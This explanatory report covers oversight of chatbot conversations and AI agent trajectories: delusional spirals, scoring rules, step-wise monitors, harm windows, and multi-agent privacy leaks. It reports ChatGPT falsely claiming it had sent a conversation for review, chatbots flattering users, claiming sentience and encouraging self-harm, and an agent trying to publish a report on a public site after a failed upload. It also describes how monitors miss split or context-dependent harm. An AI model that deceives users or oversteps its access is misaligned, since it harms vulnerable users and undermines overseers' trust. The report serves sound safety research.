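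When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it was sending the conversation for internal review, and repeated the claim when he asked whether it was true. ChatGPT cannot do this, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, whose first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. Fortune (2025) reports that the experience left him worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder.

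A reviewer with a list of ChatGPT's functions could have caught the false promise by reading a single reply. The delusion is harder to catch by reading replies one at a time, because it grew out of a month of agreement and praise, which are normal in chatbot replies.

### Would counting flags have been enough?

Single messages in the Brooks case did show signs of trouble. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released classifiers, programs that label messages, for studying users' emotional well-being. A news report, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, describes how Adler ran some of them on a sample of 200 messages. The classifiers marked more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90 percent as affirming his uniqueness. OpenAI had not committed to using the classifiers in practice, and Futurism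 notes that it hadn't said whether it was using them.

One such flag is weak evidence, since a chatbot may also be flagged for agreeing with a sensible plan. Suppose the classifier flags 40 percent of messages in ordinary chats. An alarm that went off at any flag would go off in nearly every conversation. But if messages were flagged independently, a hundred ordinary ones would produce about 40 flags and very rarely more than 55, while a hundred of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks would produce more than 85. So counting the flags would probably have been enough to make someone look at this conversation. To that extent the harm was an accumulating property, and OpenAI already had the tools to find it.

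The 40 percent is invented, though, and the size of the gap depends on it. Messages in one conversation also tend to resemble each other, so some harmless chats would go well above 55.

A high count also doesn't show that anyone is deluded. Someone writing a comic novel about saving the world might get just as much agreement and praise as Brooks, who believed he really was saving it. To tell these cases apart, an overseer has to read both sides of the conversation, and sometimes a lot of it. One user in a later study began by having a chatbot write fiction and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

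### Nineteen users' chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The logs came from 19 people, many of them members of a support group, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of the period the logs cover.

The researchers drew up 28 codes, each for one kind of message, such as a chatbot's claim to be sentient or a user's mention of suicide. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each code. The model's input included only that message and the three before it, so this method also checks the conversation in parts, though each part is slightly longer than a single message.

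More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent of their messages, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their own messages.

Some of the worst replies were dangerous on their own. Two researchers checked by hand the messages in which users expressed suicidal or violent thoughts. After the 69 suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4 percent of the time, and encouraged or enabled self-harm 9.9 percent of the time. After the 82 violent messages, it discouraged violence 16.7 percent of the time and encouraged it a third of the time, although one passage of the paper gives the rate of encouragement as 17 percent. An overseer who read one exchange at a time could catch all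 of these failures.

Expressions of romantic interest and claims of sentience had the strongest links to conversation length. After a message from either side that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was on average more than 50 percent longer. Moore, Anthis and colleagues controlled for how far into the conversation the message came, but they can't tell whether such messages keep people talking or whether people who talk for hours end up exchanging them. So the logs don't prove that the chatbots' behaviour got worse as conversations went on.

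They also can't show how common these spirals are, or how far the rates exceed those of ordinary users, because everyone in the sample had reported harm. Gemini's labels are imperfect too. They matched the human majority on 77.9 percent of the messages checked. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.57 overall but only 0.08 for messages in which a chatbot misrepresents its abilities, as ChatGPT did when it told Brooks that it had alerted OpenAI. The 0.08 is understandable, since the messages don't reveal what the chatbot can do.

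### How to test a conversation

Researchers can't ethically expose vulnerable people to a chatbot that might harm them, so they mostly test long conversations in one of two ways. In the first, another language model plays the user, following a character description and responding to whatever the tested model writes. *SimAI* (2026), for example, uses 42 simulated users to study how models respond to vulnerable people over long conversations.

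The alternative is to replay a recorded conversation. The tested model receives the real transcript up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people in the same chat logs. It scored each new reply but didn't add it to the conversation, so the next test still used the original chatbot's words. A replay preserves what real people wrote, but it can't show where the conversation would have gone with a different chatbot, and a more careful one might never have reached that point.

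Researchers must also decide how to turn the replies into a score. The table applies three rules to invented conversations of five replies each.

| What happens | Last reply only | Any failed reply | Share of failed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot endorses a delusion in reply 2 and takes it back in reply 3 | Pass | Fail | 20% |
| The chatbot resists four times, then gives in | Fail | Fail | 20% |
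| Each reply goes slightly further than the one before, but none fails | Pass | Pass | 0% |

Only a judge who reads the whole conversation can fail the third one. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, where two research assistants and GPT-5 each graded 56 conversations. Each conversation had 20 turns, where a turn is a user's message and the reply to it. Grading whole conversations takes far more reading per verdict, which is one reason the simpler rules are common.

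Scoring only the last reply can also make the result depend on when the tester happens to stop. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which a user kept repeating a false statement, such as that a square has five sides, to seven models. Depending on the model, between 0.08 and 12.3 percent of replies affirmed the statement, and some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it.

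The any-failed-reply rule has a different problem. Longer conversations are more likely to count as failures even if the model's behaviour doesn't change, because they give it more chances to fail. If a model has a 3 percent chance of failing on each reply, independent of the others, it will fail at least once in 46 percent of 20-reply conversations and 95 percent of 100-reply conversations.

### Conversations that start clean

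In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, for violations of nine rules. These say, for example, that a chatbot shouldn't flatter users, claim to have feelings or let a user go on treating it as a real person. They found 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no rule but a later one did. They counted these as failures under the any-failed-reply rule, though a check of the first reply alone would have passed them.

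They then replayed these conversations to 16 newer models. For each conversation, they listed the rules that its messages might lead a model to break and checked the model's replies against each one. A model failed a check if any of its replies broke the rule. Grok-4.7, the best performer, failed 20.1 percent of these checks, compared with 13.8 percent in a separate test on opening messages alone. GPT-6-Astra failed 24.0 percent, compared with 19.2 percent on opening messages.

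The increase doesn't show that the models got worse as they went on. The two tests used different conversations, and Huang and colleagues attribute part of the increase to each check covering several replies. If Grok-4.7 had failed each check at its opening rate of 13.8 percent, independently in every reply, it would have failed 25.7 percent of checks after two replies. Its actual failure rate was lower, probably because replies within a conversation tend to pass or fail together.

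The models' ranking is better evidence, because all of them had the same number of chances. It stayed broadly similar, but Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth to 11th and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th. Both flattered users and imitated human speech far more often in the longer conversations. Someone who chose between models using only the opening messages would have missed this weakness.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that single questions can be a good substitute for conversations. The paper studies *long-term memory*, the notes about a user that a chatbot keeps from earlier conversations and reads at the start of new ones. A model fails if it brings in an irrelevant note or shifts its answer towards a belief recorded in the notes. The researchers placed 150 of their questions at the end of longer conversations with a simulated user. The earlier turns led up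 to the question in some conversations and were about something else in others.

When only the last reply counted, models failed about as often as when they got the question alone. Counting a failure in any reply raised the failure rate to about the same level as when the researchers asked the single question three times and counted any failure. This suggests that the extra failures came from having more chances to fail.

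This result has limits. The median model already failed 97.8 percent of the time on the questions about beliefs without any conversation, so it had almost no room to get worse. The questions about irrelevant notes, where the median failure rate was 53 percent, are a fairer test. A conversation that ends in a prepared question is also quite different from a month in which a user and a chatbot build a belief together.

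### The same request after a longer history

A cleaner way to measure the effect of a conversation is to keep the final request fixed and change only what comes before it. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) did this by placing ordinary requests after earlier turns on related topics, up to eight user messages in all. Every request made sense without the earlier turns. A judge model then compared the tested model's reply with its reply to the request alone. If the conversation made no difference, each reply would win about half the time.

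The reply in conversation won 40.2 percent of the time for GPT-5 Chat, 47.6 percent for GPT-5.2, and 34.0 percent for Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model. Qwen 3 8B did slightly better in conversation, at 53.2 percent. An older GPT-4 model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, and their quality affected the scores, so some of the loss may come from following a weaker example.

Training explains part of the gap. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Olmo model on 10,000 artificial multi-turn conversations, and its win rate against its own single replies rose from 30.1 to 42.9 percent. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), which covers fields such as medicine, finance and law, reports that factual accuracy also falls over several turns. These tests measure general quality, but a chatbot that becomes less accurate as a conversation goes on is also less able to correct a user's false belief.

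Moore, Mock and colleagues tested how a chatbot responded to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts. They kept the user's latest message the same but added 350 earlier messages from the original conversation to each history. The rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent.

A chatbot might do worse after a long history because it copies bad replies already in the transcript. Moore, Mock and colleagues controlled for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and romantic or similarly intimate behaviour by about 6, so length seems to have some effect of its own on these behaviours. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping users to cause harm.

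A long conversation can also make a model's replies safer. *AI Psychosis in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) examines how conversation history affects replies to delusional beliefs. According to 404 Media, the models that scored higher on safety became more cautious as the conversation went on, while Grok and Gemini did worst. This makes sense if a careful model treats the history as evidence. One strange remark may be a joke, but fifty suggest that the user needs help, and the chatbot can see all fifty just as an overseer could.

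### Right about the claim, wrong in the conversation

A model can affirm a delusional claim in conversation even though it correctly criticises the same claim in isolation. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, November 2026) found this when it tested Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model with simulated users who made delusional claims.

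Kartikay Luthra also tried to correct the models partway through by telling them to be honest, telling them that their engagement had made the user more confident, or having them assess their own behaviour. Each correction made the models push back, but once the simulated user returned to the subject, they drifted back into affirming the claims within a few turns. Neither describing the user as senior in their field nor removing the emotional content had a clear effect.

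Luthra's best explanation is that the model follows the pattern of its own earlier replies, so a brief correction can't outweigh a long record of agreement. He hasn't tested this, and he ran most of the interventions only on Haiku, with small samples. The *DelusionEval* result suggests that earlier replies aren't the only cause, since conversation length had an effect even after the researchers had allowed for those replies. Researchers could test the idea more directly by replaying a conversation with the chatbot's earlier agreement replaced by neutral answers and the user's messages unchanged. If the model then criticised the claims, its earlier agreement would be the likely reason it hadn't done so before.

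If the result holds up, the model's agreement is an interaction property of the claim and the conversation around it. A developer who tested the model on delusional claims one at a time would conclude that it handles them well. Monitoring is easier than testing here because the affirming reply is itself visibly wrong, so an overseer who read it would have a good chance of noticing.

### Do simulated users exaggerate the harm?

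Luthra's simulated users kept returning to their delusions. A real person might have accepted the correction or lost interest, so such simulations could make chatbots look more dangerous than they are. *SimAI* acknowledges that its safety estimates depend on how clinically realistic its simulated users are. Realism is also hard to judge. *VERA-MH* (2026), which uses simulated users to test chatbots on mental health, notes that clinicians may judge the conversations against talk therapy, although people usually write to chatbots much more directly.

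The error can also go the other way. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and rarely showed realistic frustration, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. These were practical tasks, so the result may not carry over to delusions. But a simulated user who is too cooperative might also give up a delusion more easily than a real person would.

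The real logs show that chatbots behave this way with real users as well as artificial ones. They also suggest that tests can understate the problem. The table shows how often each kind of behaviour appeared in three sets of replies to the same users.

| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Romantic or similarly intimate behaviour | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
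| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Helping users to cause harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

About 64 percent of the original replies came from GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o behaved much better in the replay. Some of this improvement comes from selection, because Moore, Mock and colleagues chose passages where the original replies were bad, and a model whose replies vary will usually do better on a second try. The rest may come from what the replay left out, such as the app's standing instructions and its memory of other conversations. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT through both the app and the interface for programmers because of such differences, and because researchers almost never test the app that people use.

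The logs don't show how common the harm is. WildChat gives a broader view of ordinary use, and Huang and colleagues had to search millions of its prompts to collect a few hundred clear violations in casual conversation. Their count doesn't give the rate of violations, because their filters were strict and covered only some topics. But it is consistent with most conversations being harmless and a small number going badly wrong.

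### Starting a new chat

Starting again with an empty conversation might not have helped the 19 users much, even if the accumulated conversation causes the trouble. Their median conversation was only 14 messages long, and some had hundreds of conversations over a few months. One user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into new chats.

Long-term memory can do the same thing automatically. A note that a user holds some belief is harmless, and so is a neutral question on the subject, but together they can produce a biased answer. Pulipaka and colleagues found that sycophancy fell substantially when they turned memory off, and that models brought in irrelevant notes 2 to 12 times less often when the notes were swapped between users. So the fault depended on the particular combination of notes and question, and reviewing either alone would miss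 it.

The researchers tried filtering the notes, passing on only those whose meaning was close enough to the question. At the strictest setting they report, sycophantic failures fell from 88 to 14 percent, but the models failed to use helpful notes 97 percent of the time, up from 20 percent. Written instructions worked better when they told the model to use only relevant notes and never to treat a user's opinions as facts.

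### Safeguards for long chats

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o overly flattering. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Moore, Anthis and colleagues report that in August of that year OpenAI described plans to direct users in distress to outside help and to send conversations for human review when a user indicated a risk of physical harm. Brooks's conversations might not have met that condition, since his delusion was mostly about saving people.

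On its alignment blog, OpenAI also describes conversations that a model flagged for review. In one, a user asked the assistant to rewrite a message requesting a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The assistant had earlier cautioned against asking for money, but it wrote a polished request. A reviewer who saw only the last exchange might have taken it for ordinary help with writing.

Even a monitor that reads whole conversations will raise mostly false alarms if dangerous conversations are rare, a problem it shares with the search for biased datasets. If one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, fewer than 1 percent of its alarms will be correct. Moore, Anthis and colleagues recommend using their labels only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read. They also suggest that trained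 crisis responders could read flagged chats and join the conversation, because many of the 19 users went through repeated crises and a helpline number may not be enough for everyone.

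## Agent actions: steps that pass and a task that goes wrong

An AI agent can delete a file or send an email before anyone has read what it plans to do. Its *trajectory* is the ordered record of every action it took on a task and every result that came back, such as the contents of a file or an error message.

Suppose a company's AI assistant has permission to read personnel files, write summaries and send email. A manager asks it to tell a recruitment agency what cover the company needs this spring. The assistant opens the file on staff absences, which is marked confidential. It condenses the file to one line and emails it to the agency. The line says that Dana Reed is having medical treatment until May and her team needs cover. The company allows all three actions, and the assistant performs them every day, but together they disclose an employee's medical treatment to outsiders.

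The email alone doesn't show that its information came from a confidential file, and the step where the assistant opens the file doesn't show where the contents will go. The disclosure is an interaction property of the file and the recipient, so a monitor has to see both. The history so far is enough if the monitor checks it when the assistant proposes the email. The finished record contains the same evidence, but it is complete only after the agency has received the email.

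Both kinds of monitoring are in use. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies review transcripts of their internal agents after the actions have run. A monitor model flags material for people to examine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each action of the company's coding agent before it runs. In one case inside Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

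### When any flag counts against the whole task

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless steps, and its errors are independent. The chance that a clean task of 100 steps gets no flags is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. A rule that flags a task whenever the monitor flags any step will therefore flag about 87 percent of these clean tasks. To reduce that to 5 percent, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about one in 2,000 harmless steps. Real errors tend to cluster in the same tasks, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

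How much false alarms disrupt a task also depends on what happens after a flag. In Claude Code, a flag blocks one action, and the agent then looks for another route or asks the user. The program goes back to asking the user to approve actions only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If false alarms were independent and hit 2 percent of actions, fewer than one in 1,000 tasks of 100 steps would reach three in a row. But a blocked agent may try something similar next, so false alarms probably come in runs more often than that.

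People who approve an agent's actions one at a time rarely reject any. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked it 89 percent of the time. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. The planted command was also dangerous by itself, so the experiment doesn't show how well either check finds harmful combinations of actions.

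### One step at a time or all at once

The two ways of reading are easier to compare on written reasoning, where experts can say which step is wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions that three leading models had written in numbered steps. Physicists and language models identified the first false step in each faulty solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Eight models then served as monitors, either reading a complete solution and giving one verdict, or seeing it one step at a time and judging each new step with the earlier ones in view. In the second case, a solution counted as flagged if any of its steps was flagged.

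| Average over eight monitors | Whole solution | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (0.5 is chance) | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Faulty solutions where the monitor named the first false step | 26.1% | 19.6% |
| Faulty solutions missed | 38.3% | 42.2% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions the monitor flags and the share of clean solutions it passes.

One monitor, DeepSeek V4 Flash, flagged about 82 percent of clean solutions when it worked step by step. If each solution had ten steps and errors were independent, that would take a false-alarm rate of about 16 percent per step. But the same model flagged 92 percent of clean solutions when it read them whole, so it was a bad monitor even without the any-flag rule. Claude Fable 5, the best of the eight, wrongly flagged only 3 percent of clean solutions step by step. Even that might be too many for an agent,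 because under the same assumptions, a monitor with the same per-step error rate would flag about 28 percent of clean 100-step tasks.

Yeadon and colleagues warn that the two conditions weren't matched, since the step-by-step monitors made many more decisions and never saw what came next. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much worse monitors do when they judge early. It is also small enough that the step-by-step figure falls within the margin of error for whole solutions (0.605 to 0.666).

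Reading the whole solution also has a weakness, because the ending can sway the monitor's verdict. Monitors that were told the correct final answer caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but no more of the 24 solutions that contained a false step and ended in the right answer. The researchers then gave seven monitors a false "correct" answer that matched the solution's own mistake. These monitors flagged a share of the wrong-answer solutions that was 66 points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer.

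In 177 cases, a monitor located the exact first error when it had no answer to go by. When it was given a false answer that matched the flawed solution, it passed 98 of those solutions. The monitors also flagged many more clean solutions when given a false answer that contradicted them, and in 83 percent of the new flags they blamed a particular step in the middle of the reasoning.

A monitor can reasonably rely on a trusted answer if that answer is reliable, but then it isn't checking the argument. A monitor of agents could make the same mistake when a trajectory ends in a successful result. The experiment doesn't measure how well monitors would detect deliberate sabotage, because the physics errors were ordinary slips and the right answer rested on a substantially faulty argument in only two of the 24 cases.

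### Judging an action in its context

In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that uses the task, the access rules and the earlier steps to judge each action just before it runs. The monitor can let the action proceed, ask for clarification or stop it.

Each unsafe training trajectory has three marked steps: the first at which a monitor could detect the risk, the one that breaks the rules, and the last at which an intervention still prevents the harm. The monitor's reward for each decision depends on where it falls relative to these steps. Before the first sign of risk, only continuing earns credit. Between that sign and the violation, asking earns 1 point and stopping earns half a point. At the last step that can still prevent the harm, only stopping earns credit. Scoring whole trajectories instead would penalize the monitor's correct early decisions for a later mistake.

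The table shows results on five benchmarks with 4,033 trajectories. A task counts as flagged if the monitor intervenes at any step.

| Monitor | Type | Unsafe tasks not stopped in time | Safe tasks never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General model | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General model | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | Step monitor | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | Step monitor | 27.6% | 80.0% |
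| StepGuard | Step monitor | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| AgentDoG | Trajectory monitor | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| ShieldAgent | Trajectory monitor | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | Content filter | 75.6% | 48.7% |

The content filter missed three quarters of the violations, which often look harmless on their own. The two trajectory monitors stopped nearly all the harm, but they also flagged most of the safe tasks. That may be partly because their developers designed them to give one verdict on a finished record, while this test counts any flag along the way. StepSafe balances stopping harm against interrupting safe tasks better than the other small monitors do, though it still interrupts a fifth to a quarter of safe tasks. The best general models do better with only a prompt.

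A test on matched pairs gives better evidence that StepSafe uses the context. Gu and colleagues paired 327 unsafe trajectories with safe ones for the same task, so a model couldn't tell them apart by subject matter alone. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model judged both trajectories correctly in 36 percent of pairs and flagged both as unsafe in 55 percent. After training, it judged both correctly in 76 percent.

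Language models produced the step labels for both training and testing. GPT-5.6 Luna read each complete trajectory and placed the three marks, and a second model checked its labels. Gu and colleagues compared how often monitors flagged unsafe tasks at any point with how often they flagged them before the labelled moment of harm. The two rates differed by at most 2.3 points for 12 of 14 monitors. If the labels had placed the harm too early, the rates would have differed more. But the comparison can't detect labels that place the harm too late, which would credit monitors with stopping harm that had already happened.

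### The harm window

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) call the period in which a flag is useful the *harm window*. It opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when the agent completes the harm. In one of their examples, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 would stop the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would come too late.

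In the office task, a monitor has only one step at which to catch the problem. The assistant has done nothing wrong until it proposes the email, and nobody can recall the email once it is sent. Waiting would give the monitor more evidence, such as the agency's reply, but too late to prevent the disclosure. If the assistant had only saved a draft, checking later would have done no harm. The case for judging early is therefore strongest for actions that nobody can undo, which are among those Anthropic's classifier aims to block.

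Some people split harmful work so that each part looks innocent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case from 2025. Pramod and colleagues generated records of tasks split this way and tested many monitors on them, allowing each monitor to flag up to 10 percent of harmless records. The table shows four monitors that all ran on Gemma 4.

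| What the monitor judges | Harmful records flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, seen alone | 78% | 33% |
| The agent's current action, with the full history | 94% | 43% |
| The conversation so far, at every message | 96% | 17% |
| Quotes that a first model picks from the history | 93% | 50% |

Access to the history raised detection from 78 to 94 percent. But a monitor with no history caught most of the harmful records, so most of them contained at least one message that looked suspicious on its own. Only the records it missed can be cases where no single message reveals the harm. More history isn't always better. The monitor that read only selected quotes had the best timing, and Pramod and colleagues cite earlier work by Arike and colleagues in which monitors often did better when they saw less.

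Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, and many of these were probably reasonable. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that the agent was often taking a preparatory step. Only one of the 21 came before anything harmful had appeared in the record. The start of the window is also uncertain. A language model chose it, and when a different model did the same for 40 records, it picked the same message in 67.5 percent of them. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 points. Choosing each monitor's alarm threshold on separate data, as a real overseer would have to, lowered the share by about 12 points on average.

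The monitors also reacted to how a conversation sounded. In some records, the agent refused at the point where the harm would have begun. Most of the models tested still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these records, even when told to judge the agent's actions. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, so the rates could differ for real agents.

Monitoring a task as it happens can also take a lot of computation. A monitor that rereads the full history at each step of a 100-step task reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps' worth of text, about 50 times as much as one that reads the finished record once. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a way to avoid this by reading a language model's internal activity as it processes the record. The model processes the text in order, so its activity at each point already reflects everything before it, and one pass gives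 a running score. The researchers used this method to look for the point at which the danger became detectable in two unsafe trajectories that ordinary content filters had passed, but two cases are too few to show how well the timing works in general.

### Capabilities that are safe apart

A company could also try to prevent the disclosure by checking what each agent can do before any task begins. Spera proves that certifying agents separately isn't enough. The proof uses a set of capabilities and a list of rules, each of which lets whoever holds certain capabilities gain another. The *closure* of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is *A* plus everything the rules eventually add to it. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

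Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be two harmless capabilities and *f* a forbidden one, and let the only rule be that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*. Then

cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}

cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}

cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

In the office, *u*₁ could be reading confidential files, *u*₂ emailing outsiders and *f* disclosing private data. The same argument covers two agents that each hold half of a secret. The argument depends on a rule that needs two capabilities at once. If every rule needed only one, a pair of agents could reach only what one or the other could reach alone.

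The proof assumes no agent ever loses a capability. That is realistic for information, because an agent that passes on a file's contents can't take them back. It is not realistic for a permission that expires after an hour. The proof also assumes the agents pool everything they hold, which exaggerates the danger if they can't communicate.

Spera shows that an overseer with a complete list of the rules and of everything forbidden can work out the smallest dangerous combinations in advance, then quickly check whether a group's pooled capabilities include any of them. Working out the combinations can take impractically long for a large system. The most demanding assumption is that such a list already exists, and the people who specified the software for Leveson's chemical reactor did not have one.

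Spera's figure of 42.6 percent, the share of tasks that need several capabilities at once, combines two benchmarks. The rate was 47.4 percent in ToolBench, which records agents using many online services, and 36.5 percent in TaskBench, which breaks tasks down into tool calls. For ToolBench, a program inferred which steps depended on which. Two people labelled a sample of 50 records by hand and largely agreed with each other, but Spera acknowledges that the program might still overcount or undercount. TaskBench came with its own labels. Spera planned to repeat the count on two more benchmarks but gives no results for them.

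A ban on dangerous combinations of capabilities would also stop a lot of useful work. The office assistant needs both to read confidential files and to send email, and on most days it does both without disclosing anything. *Unsafe Only in Combination* instead proposes a shield that checks an agent's tool calls for dangerous combinations, such as untrusted text together with private data and a channel to the outside, and changes the call only as much as needed to make it safe. On three benchmarks, the shield cut the success rate of attacks from 27.0 to 1.2 percent.

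Anthropic made a similar change to its classifier, which now looks up the destination of a code upload before the upload runs. The same upload can be routine if the destination is private and a leak if it is public. After Anthropic gave the classifier this and other information about its surroundings, it missed 7 percent of artificial attacks, down from 12 percent.

### Summaries of summaries

Some harm is spread over so many tasks that even a complete trajectory looks innocent. A customer who has an agent click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with thousands of false clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic looked for such patterns after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Scoring each interaction with a classifier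 doesn't help much, because the scores don't record what the clicks have in common.

Their method has two layers. A language model first summarizes each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens, stating what the user wanted and what happened. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so a model can then read them together, usually one customer's at a time, and write a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the possible harm and cites typical interactions. If a human reviewer agrees that the pattern looks suspicious, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the others.

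The model has instructions to flag a list of known harms and anything else that is clearly harmful, so the overseer doesn't have to specify every dangerous combination beforehand. Apart from tests by people whose job was to misuse the system, the worst behaviour that Sumers and colleagues found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Anthropic staff compared a sample of first-layer summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96 percent accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. Sumers and colleagues say the second-layer reports were also highly reliable, but give no figure and note that their quality is harder to measure. They also can't say how many harmful patterns the method missed.

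*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) independently tested the method on agents that operate computers. Layered summaries helped monitors recognize harmful tasks, and helped Claude 4 Sonnet more than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is encouraging, but recognizing a harmful task is different from finding a pattern across hundreds of tasks that each look harmless.

For this to work, the first layer has to keep details that look important only in combination, but the model that writes each summary sees just one interaction. A summary can include enough to judge that interaction and still leave out what connects it to the rest. If every summary says that the agent clicked a button but not which advertisement the button belonged to, the second model can't tell that all the clicks were on the same advertisement.

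## Several agents together: secrets, biases and prices that no single agent holds

An overseer can read everything one AI agent does and still miss harm that comes from several agents together. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes a company with three agents, each answering questions from its own table. One table matches customer numbers with names, another lists what each customer bought, and the third holds insurance claims. Someone who questions all three agents learns that a certain customer number belongs to John, and that this customer bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit but has no diagnosed heart condition. The obvious conclusion is that John is worried about his heart and checking it himself, though no table records this. John may have bought the kit for his mother, but an employer or insurer might still act on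 the guess.

### Deciding which questions to refuse

Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios of this kind. In some, an attacker tries to piece together a private fact, and in others the questioner combines tables for a legitimate purpose, such as finding duplicate insurance claims. The attacker always ran on Qwen3-32B, and the agents it questioned ran on Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of attacks that failed and the second is the percentage of legitimate requests that succeeded.

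| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| The same, with a list of sensitive combinations and past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Reasoning about the questioner's aims | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| One agent voting several times | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
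| Agents sharing histories and voting | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

Ordinary reasoning seems to have given Qwen and Gemini no protection. Attacks and legitimate requests failed at the same rate, 31.1 percent with Qwen and 34.1 percent with Gemini. Most of these failures were probably mistakes in fetching and combining the answers, which would affect attackers and honest questioners equally.

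The agents stopped many more attacks, 89 to 97 percent, when they estimated what the questioner already knew and might be trying to work out. But their success rate on legitimate requests fell to between 53 and 62 percent. An agent that sees only its own conversation can't tell whether the questioner already has the other pieces of information, so it has to refuse whenever that seems possible.

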